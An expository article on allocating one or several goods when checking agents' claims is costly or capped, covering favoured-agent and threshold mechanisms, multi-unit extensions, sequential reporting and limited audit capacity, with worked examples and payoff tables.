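# Allocating several goods when checking claims is costly or limited

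## The problem with a single good

Allocation with costly verification is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and may misreport it. A decision-maker has something to give away, such as a research grant, a job slot or the site of a new hospital. Several candidates want it, and each knows more than the decision-maker about what would happen if it were chosen. The candidates cannot pay for the good. The decision-maker can check a claim before acting on it, but checking takes money or time. An overseer that receives more AI-generated proposals than it can examine faces roughly this problem, though the theory's assumptions may not hold there.

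Economists have studied the cost of checking claims since Robert Townsend's work of 1979, but the early models had a single informed party and allowed payments. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, ruled out payments and had several agents compete. Bayrak et al. (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, credit them with the first formal model of the problem. The 2014 model allocates only one good, but it already contains most of the logic for several.

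### The model

A principal decides how to allocate one good among n agents who all want it. Giving the good to agent i is worth tᵢ to the principal. Only agent i knows this number, which is called the agent's type. Types are never negative, and they are independent, so one agent's type carries no information about another's. For each agent, the principal knows the distribution function F, which describes how likely each value of the type is.

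The principal can check an agent at a cost c, and a check reveals the agent's type perfectly. The only penalty for an agent whose report is found to be false is losing the good, and a check costs the agent nothing. Every agent wants the good, so each maximizes its chance of getting it. How much an agent wants the good doesn't affect whether it lies, because a stronger desire scales the payoffs from honesty and lying by the same factor.

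Before anyone reports, the principal commits to a rule that determines who gets the good and whom the principal checks for every possible set of reports. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the principal can do as well with a simple rule as with one that involves several rounds of talk and inspection. In the simple rule, each agent reports its type once, the principal checks at most one agent, and an agent who passes a check receives the good. They also show that the principal can limit itself to incentive compatible rules, under which no agent gains by misreporting if the others are truthful.

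### Why a liar's true type does not matter

When an agent reports type t, let P(t) be its chance of getting the good and Q(t) its chance of getting the good after a check, both averaged over everything the other agents might report. Economists call these interim probabilities because the agent knows its own type at this stage but not its rivals'.

Suppose the agent's true type is t but it reports r. If the principal checks, the agent gets nothing. The lie succeeds only if the principal accepts the report without checking it, which happens with probability P(r) − Q(r). This probability doesn't depend on t, so a hopeless candidate and a nearly adequate one who send the same false report are equally likely to succeed.

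This is unusual, and it simplifies the problem a great deal. Normally a designer has to compare what each type gets from honesty with what that same type gets from its best lie. Here all types face the same menu of lies, so the type with the strongest temptation is whichever does worst by telling the truth. Write φ for that worst chance, the lowest value that P(t) takes over all the agent's possible types. This is the agent's guarantee. If honesty is good enough for the worst-off type, it is good enough for every other type too, so the rule is incentive compatible exactly when φ ≥ P(r) − Q(r) for every report r. Rearranged:

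Q(r) ≥ P(r) − φ

The chance that a report is checked and accepted must be at least its total chance of acceptance minus the agent's guaranteed chance of getting the good. Suppose an agent gets the good at least 20% of the time whatever its type, and a very high report wins 90% of the time. The principal must then check and accept that report at least 70% of the time. A liar who copies it gets the good without a check at most 20% of the time, which is no better than the worst type gets by reporting honestly. Only checks on reports that would otherwise be accepted count, because checking an agent who was not going to get the good does not deter lying.

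Since checks cost money, the principal will do no more of them than it must, and the inequality holds as an equality. Put Q(t) = P(t) − φ into the principal's payoff and each agent contributes, on average,

E[P(t)·t − c·Q(t)] = E[P(t)·(t − c)] + c·φ

The difference t − c is the agent's net value. The right-hand side can be read as the principal paying for a check on every winner and then receiving a refund of c for each unit of guarantee. But a guarantee also commits the principal to accepting an agent some of the time even when its type is poor.

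Once the guarantees are fixed, the principal chooses the chances of winning to make the average of P(t)·(t − c) as large as possible. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, give a short proof of the form of the solution. Because there is only one good, the chance that it goes to someone with a type above a given level cannot exceed the chance that anyone has a type above that level. Kim Border showed in 1991 that interim probabilities that rise with the type are feasible exactly when they satisfy all conditions of this kind, with a level for each agent. The principal can then proceed greedily, giving the highest net value the largest chance possible, then doing the same for the next highest, and continuing down until the guarantees use up what is left. The result is a threshold mechanism. Above some cutoff the agent with the highest net value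 always wins, and below it every type of an agent has the same chance φ of winning.

### The favoured agent

For a given cutoff, the principal's payoff is linear in the guarantees, so it is optimal to give the whole available guarantee to one agent and none to the others. Ben-Porath and colleagues call the resulting rule a favoured-agent mechanism. The principal names a favoured agent and a threshold in advance. If every other agent reports a net value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good and the principal checks nobody. If at least one other agent reports a net value above the threshold, the principal checks the agent with the highest reported net value, who may be the favoured agent, and gives that agent the good if its report is true. Their main result is that a rule is optimal if and only if it amounts to a lottery over the best favoured-agent mechanisms.

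The principal can avoid some checks by deciding in advance which agent gets the good when nobody else has a strong claim. Suppose at first that the principal always checks the agent with the highest report. If every report is below the checking cost c, a check isn't worthwhile, so the principal can give the good to anyone and may as well always choose agent 1. Now suppose agent 1 reports a type above c and everyone else reports below c. The original rule would have the principal check agent 1. But agent 1 would get the good whatever it reported, so it has no reason to exaggerate and the principal can skip the check.

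The threshold can then go higher than this. Let v be the best net value among the other agents. Giving the good to the favoured agent unchecked is worth E[t], its average type. Opening the contest is worth E[max(t − c, v)], the better of the two after paying for a check. The principal is indifferent between these when v = t* − c, where t* solves

E[t] = E[max(t, t*)] − c

The threshold in net value is therefore t* − c, and when checks cost the same for everyone, a rival must report a type above t* to exceed it. The equation for t* sets the gap between E[max(t, t*)] and E[t] equal to c. This gap is the average amount by which the favoured agent's type falls short of t*, counting zero when it does not, and it equals the area under F up to t*. An easier way to find t* is therefore to find the point at which this area reaches c. The cutoff depends only on the lower part of the distribution, so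 raising the favoured agent's types that are already above t* does not change it.

The best agent to favour is the one with the highest t* − c. All else equal, this means an agent who is more costly to check, whose types tend to be higher, or whose type is less uncertain, so that checking reveals less. The favoured agent may not win often. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example with one agent whose average type is 1 and who is very costly to check, and another whose type is uniform between 0.99 and 1.99 and who is almost free to check. The first agent is favoured but gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the second nearly always exceeds the threshold.

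Under the favoured-agent mechanism, an agent can become the favourite by making itself harder to check, which leaves the principal worse off. Agents may also read the choice of a favourite as bias. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that both problems could push real organisations towards other rules. They still think that something like this mechanism is common in practice under the name of a default, as when a manager has a unit in mind for a new project and looks into alternatives only if another unit makes a strong case.

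### A worked example

Suppose two agents have types distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and each check costs c = 0.08. The area under F up to t* is then t*²/2. Setting this equal to c gives t* = √(2c) = 0.4.

Favour agent 1, and let x be the cutoff that agent 2's report has to exceed. If the principal always checked the winner it would get the better of two uniform types, worth 2/3 on average, less 0.08. Favouring agent 1 saves a check whenever agent 2 is below x, which is worth c·x. It costs something only when agent 2 is below x and yet better than agent 1, and the average loss from this is x³/6. The principal's payoff is therefore

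2/3 − c + c·x − x³/6

which is largest where c = x²/2, again at x = 0.4. The saving on checks is then 0.032 and the loss from picking the wrong agent about 0.011, so the payoff is 0.587 + 0.032 − 0.011, or about 0.608.

| Rule | Average type of the winner | Average number of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always check the winner | 0.667 | 1 | 0.587 |
| Favour agent 1, cutoff 0.08 | 0.667 | 0.92 | 0.593 |
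| Favour agent 1, cutoff 0.4 | 0.656 | 0.60 | 0.608 |
| Favour agent 1, cutoff 0.6 | 0.631 | 0.40 | 0.599 |

The optimal rule skips 40% of the checks and loses very little quality. Its gain over always checking is modest, about 0.02, and comes entirely from leaving some claims unchecked. If the checking cost c increased, the cutoff would rise, reaching 1 at c = 0.5, where the principal gives the good to agent 1 and never checks.

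Because the two agents are alike, the principal can also reach 0.608 by tossing a coin to decide whom to favour, or by treating them identically throughout. In the symmetric version, if both reports are below 0.4, the principal tosses a coin to choose the winner and checks neither agent. If exactly one report is above 0.4, that agent wins and the principal checks it half the time. If both are above 0.4, the principal always checks the agent with the higher report before giving it the good. The average number of checks is again 0.6. Checking a lone high report half the time removes the gain from lying, because an agent with a low type and a weak rival would win half the time whether it reported honestly or falsely claimed a high type. The favoured-agent version gives agent 1 a guarantee of 0.4 and agent 2 none, whereas the symmetric version gives each of them 0.2.

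### What the principal must be able to do

The strongest assumption is probably that the principal can commit to the rule. If the rule works, every report is true, so a principal who has just received a high report has every reason to believe it and save the cost of the check. If agents foresee this, they gain by lying and the rule fails. The threshold is less of a worry, since the principal is indifferent at t* anyway.

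Models without commitment support this. In the insurance problem of *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, where the insurer cannot credibly promise to audit, the policyholder does best by lying some of the time. The entrepreneur in *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* likewise misreports a project's return with some probability. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) has a more encouraging result. For a class of problems in which agents hold evidence, the principal does as well without commitment as with it. The paper also uses this result to analyse certain models of costly checking, through a related model of evidence. This is a method for finding the best rule, but a principal that has promised a check would still be tempted to skip it and save the cost.

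Agents do not need to predict each other's reports under the favoured-agent mechanism, because it is ex-post incentive compatible, meaning that truth remains best for an agent who knows all the other reports. An agent who is not favoured and whose net value is below the threshold gets nothing by reporting honestly, but would also get nothing from a false high claim, since it can win only after a check that would expose the lie. If the other agents all report low values, the favoured agent wins unchecked whatever it reports. Otherwise, it can win only by passing a check. Erlanson and Kleiner prove more generally that every incentive compatible rule in this model has an ex-post incentive compatible counterpart with the same interim probabilities and the same expected spending on checks. They note that this equivalence fails once checks are imperfect.

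Less is known about imperfect checks. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if a check is almost perfect, something close to a favoured-agent mechanism is close to optimal. If a check is pure noise, the principal should ignore reports and choose the agent with the highest average type. They leave open the cases in between, which probably include most real inspections. Facts that no check can uncover are easier to handle. The principal has no way to make an agent reveal them, so it can treat its best estimate, given the facts a check would show, as the agent's type.

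A principal may also prefer to keep the good, and the model can allow for this by treating the principal as one more agent with a known type. If keeping the good is worth enough (more than t* − c = 0.32 in the two-agent example), the principal becomes the favourite and nobody else receives the good without being checked.

The optimal rule also depends on how severely the principal can punish a false claim. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study a principal who learns the winner's type for free after the allocation but can take back only part of the prize. They find that the principal must then stop distinguishing among the highest claims and among the lowest. In *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, Li (2017) combines costly checks with limited penalties and finds that a single threshold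 is still optimal when there are few agents, but that with more agents the top claims must all have the same chance of winning.

### From one good to several

The smallest interesting example with more than one good has three agents and two goods, with types again uniform between 0 and 1. If the principal picks two winners at random, each is worth 0.5 on average, for a total of 1.00. The three types average 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 from highest to lowest, so a principal who knew them would pick the top two, worth 1.25 together on average. Checking can therefore add at most 0.25, before subtracting its cost. Without checks, the principal can't do better than 1.00, because all three agents would claim a type of 1.

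The condition Q(r) ≥ P(r) − φ still holds for each agent because it does not depend on the number of goods, but the rest of the problem changes. With two goods, an agent can win without being the best, and the principal can give more than one agent an unchecked place. If the limit is a fixed number of checks k rather than a cost c per check, saving a check helps only if the check has a better use elsewhere. When k is smaller than the number of goods m, the principal cannot check every winner. If only certain combinations of proposals can go ahead, accepting one may rule out another, so the proposals with the highest net values may not be a combination the principal can choose.

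## Several goods and a cost for every check

When there is only one good, the principal saves checks by deciding in advance who gets it if nobody else has a strong claim, and it can do the same for each of m goods. *Optimal multi-unit allocation with costly verification* (Chua, Hu and Liu, 2023) studies a principal with m identical goods and more than m agents, each of whom can receive at most one. The rest of the model is unchanged, and cᵢ is the cost of checking agent i. The paper calls its rule the n-ascending mechanism, where n is the number of goods, written m here.

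### As many favourites as goods

Every agent has a critical net value t* − c, where t* solves the same equation as with a single good. This value depends only on the agent's own distribution and checking cost, so a principal who receives an extra good does not have to recalculate it. The principal ranks the agents by critical value, with agent 1 the highest, and favours the top m.

The principal then works up the list from agent m to agent 1, repeating the same steps for each. At agent m's turn, the challengers are the remaining agents ranked below m. If none of them reports a net value above agent m's critical value, agent m gets a good unchecked. Otherwise the principal checks whichever of agent m and the challengers reports the highest net value, and gives that agent the good if the report is true. The winner leaves. A favourite that loses its place stays in and can challenge the next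 favourite up, whose critical value is at least as high.

Equivalently, the principal scores each agent by the larger of its critical value and its reported net value, then gives the goods to the agents with the m highest scores, breaking ties in favour of the agent higher on the list. The principal checks a winner only if that winner could have lost by reporting something lower. Favourite i therefore receives a good without being checked when at most m − i of the agents ranked below it report net values above its critical value.

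Suppose there are two goods and three agents, with types uniform between 0 and 1 and checking costs of 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. Their critical net values are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.18, so agents 1 and 2 are the favourites. If the three types are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.60, the net values (type minus checking cost) are 0.12, 0.47 and 0.58. Agent 3's net value exceeds both agent 2's critical value and agent 2's net value, so agent 3 gets a good after a check. Agent 2 then challenges agent 1 and gets the other good after a check, because its net value exceeds agent 1's critical value of 0.42. If agent 2's type were 0.45, its net value of 0.37 would be too low, and agent 1 would keep its good unchecked despite having a type of only 0.30. The principal accepts this error because avoiding it would mean giving up agent 1's unchecked place in many other cases too.

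### Three agents and two goods

In the running example, all three agents have types uniform between 0 and 1, and each check costs c = 0.08. The agents are alike, so they all have the same critical net value, 0.32, which corresponds to a reported type of 0.4. The principal can favour any two of them, say agents 1 and 2. Agent 2 is safe if agent 3 reports 0.4 or less. Agent 1 is safe unless both of the others report more than 0.4.

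| Agents reporting above 0.4 | Probability | Winners | Agents the principal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 1 and 2 | None |
| Only 1 | 0.096 | 1 and 2 | None |
| Only 2 | 0.096 | 1 and 2 | None |
| Only 3 | 0.096 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.144 | 1 and 2 | None |
| 1 and 3 | 0.144 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.144 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| All three | 0.216 | The two highest | Both winners |

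The principal makes no checks 40% of the time, one check 24% of the time and two checks 36% of the time, for an average of 0.96 checks. The same average follows from the agents' guarantees, which are 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for agent 1, 0.40 for agent 2 and zero for agent 3. There are always two winners, and on average 0.64 + 0.40 = 1.04 of them win unchecked, so the principal checks the other 0.96.

The rule can pick the wrong pair only when at most one agent is above 0.4. If agent 3 is below 0.4, it gets nothing, even when it is better than agent 1 or agent 2. If agent 3 is above 0.4 and agent 2 is below, agent 1 keeps its good even when agent 2 is better than agent 1. The first mistake lowers the winners' total value by 0.0192 on average, and the second lowers it by 0.0064. The best two types are worth 1.25 together on average, so the winners are worth 1.25 − 0.0256 = 1.2244. Checks cost 0.0768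 on average, which leaves the principal with about 1.148.

To see that 0.4 is the right cutoff here, let both favourites have the same cutoff x. The principal's payoff is then

1.25 − 2c + c·(3x − x²) − (x³/2 − x⁴/4)

and its slope in x is (3 − 2x)·(c − x²/2). The first factor is always positive, so the payoff peaks where x²/2 = c, exactly as it did with two agents and one good.

| Rule | Average total of the winners' types | Average number of checks | Payoff |
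|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Check both winners | 1.250 | 2 | 1.090 |
| Favour agent 1 only, cutoff 0.4 | 1.235 | 1.36 | 1.126 |
| Favour agents 1 and 2, cutoff 0.4 | 1.224 | 0.96 | 1.148 |
| Favour agents 1 and 2, cutoff 0.6 | 1.174 | 0.56 | 1.130 |

Favouring the right number of agents beats checking every winner by about 0.058, compared with 0.021 in the single-good example. With a second good, the principal can fill a second place without a check when the challenge is weak.

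A principal who dislikes naming favourites can draw them by lot without changing the payoff. Every agent then has a guarantee of about 0.35. In effect, if only one agent reports a type above 0.4, the principal gives that agent a good, checks the report with probability one third, and tosses a coin between the other two agents for the remaining good. If two agents report types above 0.4, both win and the principal checks each with probability one half. If all three do, it always checks both winners. An agent with a low type gains nothing by exaggerating. Against two low rivals, for instance, it wins with probability two thirds whether it is honest or falsely claims a high type. Against one high and one low rival, it wins with probability one half either way.

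### Why no other rule does better

The proof for two goods follows the single-good argument at the start and then has to deal with a complication. The principal again does the minimum of checking, Q(t) = P(t) − φ, for every agent. Write pᵢ(t) for agent i's chance of getting a good when t is the full list of types. The principal maximizes

E[Σ pᵢ(t)·(tᵢ − cᵢ)] + Σ cᵢφᵢ

and the checks have dropped out. What remains is a choice of who gets the goods.

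Chua and colleagues next fix the list of guarantees. A list is feasible exactly when each guarantee is between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most 2. For a given list the second sum is constant, so the principal wants the agents with the highest net values to win as often as possible, while giving every type of agent i at least a φᵢ chance of winning.

To honour a guarantee, the principal sometimes has to pass over a better agent for a worse one, and it should do so where this does least damage. Suppose v is a cutoff for net values. If every agent is below v, the principal loses little by handing out both goods without regard to the reports. If exactly one agent is above v, that agent should get a good, but the other good must go to somebody below v anyway, and it matters little to whom. If two or more agents are above v, giving a good to an agent below v denies it to one above v. So the region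 of low values consists of the cases with no net value above v, which would be the whole region if there were a single good, and the cases with just one. The paper's geometric picture of this region is a claw, with a palm for the cases in which every agent is below v and a finger for each agent who might be the only one above it.

The region should be just large enough to hold the guarantees. Agent i's net value is below v with probability Fᵢ(v + cᵢ), and in those cases it must win with chance φᵢ. When everyone is low there are two goods to spend on guarantees, and when one agent is high there is one. The cutoff therefore has to satisfy

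Σ φᵢ·Fᵢ(v + cᵢ) = 2·Pr(all low) + Pr(exactly one high)

In the running example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.416. Each agent is low with probability 0.4, so the guarantees must add up to 0.416/0.4 = 1.04, as they do.

The complication arises when one agent, j, has a much larger guarantee than the others. When j is the only high agent, the spare good cannot help meet j's guarantee, because j already has a good and the guarantee binds only when j is low. A single region may then be too small for j but large enough for everyone else. The solution is to use two cutoffs, a higher one for j and a lower one for the rest. If the reports fall between the two regions, j gets one good and the best of the remaining agents gets the other.

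A rule built this way is a threshold mechanism for two goods. Outside the low region, the two agents with the highest net values win. Inside it, if only one agent is high, that agent is certain to get a good, and each of an agent's low types wins with exactly the guaranteed probability. Chua and colleagues show that any feasible rule has a threshold mechanism with the same guarantees, and that an optimal rule must be equivalent to its threshold mechanism.

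That still leaves infinitely many lists of guarantees. But once the cutoffs are fixed, the payoff is linear in the guarantees, so some best list lies at a corner of the permitted set, where at most two agents have any guarantee. The paper calls the corresponding rules extreme threshold mechanisms. Apart from sets of types with zero probability, every optimal rule is one of these or a lottery over several of them. The principal therefore only has to choose two favourites and a cutoff for each.

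These choices separate into two single-good problems. With the more favoured agent, j, set aside, one good is a contest between the other favourite, i, and everyone else. The 2014 result of Ben-Porath and colleagues covers this case, so the right cutoff is agent i's critical value. The other good is a contest between agent j and the runner-up among the rest. The right cutoff is still agent j's critical value, because it is the point at which the principal is indifferent between accepting j unchecked and opening the contest to a rival of a given net value, whether that rival is the best or the second best of the others. A final comparison shows that the agent with the higher critical value should have the safer place, which gives agents 1 and 2 in that order.

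The running example splits the same way. Agents 2 and 3 compete for one good, which repeats the two-agent example and is worth about 0.608. Agent 1 competes with the lower of agents 2 and 3 for the other good, which is worth about 0.540. The two values add up to 1.148.

### What is proved, and for how many goods

The journal article proves that the rule is optimal for two goods, and that it is essentially the only optimal rule, apart from relabelling agents with equal critical values and lotteries over equally good versions of it. The proof for any number of goods is in the longer working paper that preceded the article, *Optimal Multi-unit Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chua, Hu and Liu 2020), whose first version dates from June 2019. The authors shortened the paper for publication and describe the general proof as more involved but no richer in ideas.

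Ben-Porath and colleagues reached a rule with m favoured agents by a different route in their 2019 paper on evidence. In that paper, the principal sees proof only if the agents choose to show it. Each agent can either prove its type exactly or prove nothing. An agent with evidence of a low type stays silent, so the principal cannot tell it from one without evidence. The principal values a silent agent at v*, its average value across the cases in which it cannot prove its type or prefers not to, and values an agent who proves more than v* at the proven value. With m goods, the principal gives them to the m agents it values most. The agent with the highest v* is the most favoured, since it loses only if at least m others prove higher values. After assigning one good, the principal removes that agent and repeats the procedure with the rest.

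To apply this to costly checks, they construct a matching evidence problem. Every type t above the lowest can prove its type and is worth t − c to the principal. The lowest type has no evidence and is worth t − c + c/ρ, where ρ is its probability. The extra c/ρ represents the checking costs that the guarantee saves. The lowest type occurs with probability ρ and wins with probability φ, so the extra term adds ρ · φ · c/ρ = c·φ on average, which equals the refund in the objective above.

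A small example shows that the translation gives the familiar cutoff. Suppose an agent's type is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, and c = 0.08. In the evidence problem, type 0.1 is worth 0.1 − 0.08 + 0.08/0.2 = 0.42, and type 0.3 is worth 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22. If only these two types stay silent, a silent agent is worth 0.32 on average. This is consistent, because type 0.3 would lose by proving 0.22 and type 0.5 gains by proving 0.42. Adding the checking cost back to 0.32 gives a cutoff of 0.4 in the reported type, which the equation for t* also gives for these five types.

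The method needs finitely many types. With a continuous distribution, the lowest type has probability zero, so c/ρ is undefined. One step in the paper's general proof also relies on finiteness, though Ben-Porath and colleagues conjecture that a more complex argument could replace it. Chua and colleagues work with continuous types and say their approach differs significantly. For more than two goods and continuous types, the result depends on the working paper and is supported by the finite-type result. A fine enough grid of types approximates any continuous distribution, so it would be surprising if the optimal rules differed.

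### Asking the agents in turn

If all agents report at once, an agent who knows all the other reports still does best by telling the truth, for the same reasons as with a single good. But an agent has to work through the cases one at a time to see this, and a real applicant may not do that.

Economists use a stricter standard, obvious dominance, for rules whose incentives are easy to understand. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the point where an agent would first depart from it, the worst outcome from sticking to it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. Simultaneous reporting fails this test because of the favourites. In the running example, if agent 1 has a type of 0.5 and reports it honestly, it may get nothing, since agents 2 and 3 may both report more. If it claims 0.9 instead, it may get a good, since agent 3 may report a low type and leave agent 1 unchallenged.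 The best case for lying is therefore better than the worst case for honesty. The lie is never the reason agent 1 wins, but comparing best and worst cases does not show that.

Chua and colleagues remove the problem by having agents report in sequence. An agent called on to report can then win only if the principal checks it and finds the report true. A lie at that point is certain to get the agent nothing, and the truth can't do worse. Telling the truth is therefore obviously dominant, and the article shows this for any number of goods.

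In the running example, the principal first asks agent 3 for its type. If agent 3 reports 0.4 or less, agents 1 and 2 get the goods and the principal asks for no more reports. If agent 3 reports more than 0.4, the principal asks agent 2, then checks whichever of the two reported the higher type and gives that agent a good. If the other agent reported 0.4 or less, agent 1 gets the remaining good without reporting. Otherwise, the principal asks agent 1, then checks whichever of the two remaining agents reported the higher type and gives that agent the remaining good. Asking in sequence leads to the same winners and checks as simultaneous reports, but needs an average of 1.96 reports instead of three.

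In this game, agents whose types are too low to matter are indifferent between telling the truth and lying. According to the article, a small adjustment taken from the 2014 paper makes them strictly prefer the truth without changing who wins or what the principal spends. But the sequence does not reduce the principal's temptation to skip the checks it has promised.

### How many checks the rule needs

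There are as many favourites as goods, but how much checking the principal avoids depends mostly on how many agents compete for each good. Suppose there are two goods and ten agents like those in the running example, with c = 0.08. Agent 1 wins unchecked only when at most one of its nine rivals reports more than 0.4, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Agent 2 wins unchecked only when all eight agents ranked below it report 0.4 or less, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. The principal therefore checks both winners almost every time, so the optimal rule barely differs from always checking them.

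With nine goods for the same ten agents, the principal makes about 1.5 checks on average. It starts with agent 10, the only one who is not a favourite. If agent 10 reports 0.4 or less, the principal leaves it out and checks nobody. If agent 10 reports more, the principal turns to agent 9, and it keeps moving up the list until it finds an agent at 0.4 or below and leaves that one out. Each further step adds one check and is needed 60% as often as the step before. The average is therefore 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 and so on, which stays below 1.5 however long the list is.

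| Ten agents, nine goods | Average total of the winners' types | Average number of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Check all nine winners | 4.91 | 9 | 4.19 |
| Favour nine agents, cutoff 0.4 | 4.80 | 1.48 | 4.68 |

Here checking every winner is worse than a lottery. The most that perfect information could add is 0.41, and nine checks cost 0.72.

Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this case is the same as assigning one unpleasant task, such as heading a department. Being spared the task is the good, so there is one fewer good than agents. The principal has someone in mind for the job, listens to that person's argument for being excused, and turns to the next person only if the argument is strong.

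In all these examples, the principal pays for as many checks as the rule requires given the agents' reports. With three agents and two goods, the rule requires fewer than one check on average, but two checks 36% of the time. A principal who can never make more than one check therefore cannot follow it. In *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2024) show that a hard cap on checks leads to a rule with a different structure.

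## Several goods and a fixed number of checks

Many organisations cannot pay for an extra check when an unexpectedly strong claim arrives. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, argue that a fixed limit on checks is realistic for a public body with a set number of auditors on its payroll and little time to decide. Erlanson and Kleiner give the example of work permits. An applicant's value to the country depends on factors such as education, work experience and language ability. Officials can verify these, but not for everyone who gets a permit.

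In their model, the principal has m identical goods for n agents and can check at most k agents, where k < m. Checks are free up to that limit. All agents' types come from the same distribution F between 0 and 1, and the principal loses nothing by treating the agents identically, so they all have the same P, Q and guarantee φ. The incentive condition is still Q(r) ≥ P(r) − φ. But when the principal gives out all the goods, at least m − k winners go unchecked, so checking alone can't remove the incentive to lie.

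### Why the highest reports cannot simply win

Suppose the principal gives the goods to the m highest reports and checks k of the winners. An agent with the lowest type never wins by being honest, so φ = 0 and the condition becomes Q(r) ≥ P(r). To meet it, the principal would have to check every winner, which it can't do. In the running example with two goods and one check, an agent of type 0.1 could claim a type of 1 and be sure to place in the top two. If the principal checked one of the two winners at random, the lie would succeed half the time.

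The agent lies because it gets nothing by being honest. The principal can deter the lie by giving weak agents some chance of a good, but that means accepting some of them. The problem is how to provide this chance while lowering the quality of accepted agents as little as possible.

### Improving a safe rule

Erlanson and Kleiner begin with a rule that is certainly safe. The principal checks the agents with the k highest reports, gives a good to each one whose report is true, and draws lots among the other agents for the remaining m − k goods. In the running example, the highest type is worth 0.75 on average and the lottery winner 0.375, so the payoff is 1.125.

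Under this rule, a lie can change the outcome only by moving the agent into the top k, where the principal always checks the claim. An agent who falsely claims to be type 1 therefore wins nothing, while even an agent of type 0 wins half the time by being honest. The incentive to tell the truth is stronger than it needs to be, so the principal can let some agents win on merit without a check.

The principal can use this slack by choosing between two rules at random after the reports are in. With probability one third, it uses the merit rule, which gives the goods to the agents with the two highest reports and checks the lower of the two. With probability two thirds, it follows the safe rule and checks the highest report. A liar with the highest report therefore goes unchecked only under the merit rule, one third of the time. A liar in any other position can win unchecked only through the safe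 rule's lottery, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. An honest agent with the lowest type also wins one third of the time, so no agent gains by lying. The payoff rises to 1/3 × 1.25 + 2/3 × 1.125 = 1.167. If the merit rule were any more likely, the lowest type would win less than one third of the time when honest, while a false claim of 1 would succeed more than one third of the time.

The coin still uses the lottery inefficiently. An honest agent of type t wins with probability 1/3 + 2t/3, so only the lowest type is indifferent between honesty and lying, and higher types have a stronger incentive to be honest than they need. With the coin, the principal also sometimes allocates a good by lottery when the second-highest type is excellent. The principal does better to hold the lottery when the reports are low, because a random choice does less harm then.

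It can do this with a cutoff x. Agents among the two highest reports win if they report more than x, the principal checks one of them, and agents below x draw lots for whatever is left. The cutoff cannot be too low, because the lottery would then have too few goods to keep weak agents honest. With cutoff x, the guarantee is

φ = (2/3)·x² + (1/2)·2x(1 − x) = x − x²/3

On average 2 − 3x² + x³ winners are above the cutoff, and the principal can check 1 − x³ of them. The remaining winners escape. There are 3(1 − x) agents above the cutoff on average, and each may win unchecked with probability at most φ, so

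1 − 3x² + 2x³ ≤ 3(1 − x)·(x − x²/3)

This simplifies to x² + 2x ≥ 1. The lowest cutoff that keeps everyone honest is therefore √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and the payoff is 1.222.

At this cutoff the incentive constraint binds, but the principal doesn't always use the check. About 7% of the time, all three agents report below 0.414 and the principal checks nobody, though it could have checked the highest report. The final improvement is to give the highest report a lower cutoff than the second-highest. This takes goods out of the lottery, which reduces the guarantee, so the second-highest report must pass a higher cutoff than before. The best cutoffs are about 0.350 for the highest report and 0.453 for the second-highest.

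| Rule (three agents, two goods, one check) | Guarantee φ | Average number of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for both goods | 0.667 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Check the highest report, lottery for the other good | 0.500 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Weighted coin | 0.333 | 1 | 1.167 |
| One cutoff at 0.414 | 0.357 | 0.93 | 1.222 |
| Cutoffs at 0.350 and 0.453 | 0.348 | 0.96 | 1.223 |
| Full information | – | – | 1.250 |

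Almost all the gain comes from having one cutoff. The second adds only about 0.001 here, so a principal who wants a simple rule could reasonably leave it out.

### Three limits on what strong agents can get

We can show that no rule beats the last one by looking at how many goods go to strong agents. Let W(t) be the average number of goods that go to agents with types above t. The principal's payoff equals the area under W, because a winner of type x counts once at every level t below x and so adds x to the area. The principal therefore wants W to be as high as possible at every t.

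Three things limit it. Write N for the number of agents with types above t.

| Limit | Highest possible W(t) | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | E[min(N, m)] | 2 − 3t² + t³ |
| Checks | E[min(N, k)] + nφ(1 − F(t)) | 1 − t³ + 3φ(1 − t) |
| Guarantee | m − nφF(t) | 2 − 3φt |

The goods limit holds because the principal has only m goods and each agent can use only one. The checks limit is a sum because some winners pass a check and others win unchecked. At most k winners can pass a check. An average of n(1 − F(t)) agents are above t, and each can win unchecked with probability at most φ. The guarantee limit holds because an average of nF(t) agents are below t, and each must win with probability at least φ, which leaves fewer goods for the agents above t.

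The tightest limit depends on t. In the running example with φ = 0.348, the guarantee is the tightest limit when t = 0.2, and it allows at most 1.79 goods to go to agents above t. When t = 0.4, the limit on checks is the tightest and allows at most 1.56 goods. When t = 0.7, the limit on goods is the tightest and allows at most 0.87.

The merit-with-guarantee rule is the rule under which W(t) equals the lowest of the three limits at every t. An agent's chance of winning then follows from how quickly this lower envelope falls as t rises:

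- Where the guarantee limit is the lowest, P(t) = φ.
- Where the checks limit is the lowest, P(t) is φ plus the chance that fewer than k other agents have higher types. In the example this is φ + t².
- Where the goods limit is the lowest, P(t) is the chance that fewer than m other agents have higher types. In the example this is 2t − t².

The cutoffs are the points where one limit replaces another as the tightest. In the example, an agent's chance of winning jumps from 0.348 to 0.470 at the lower cutoff and from 0.552 to 0.700 at the upper one.

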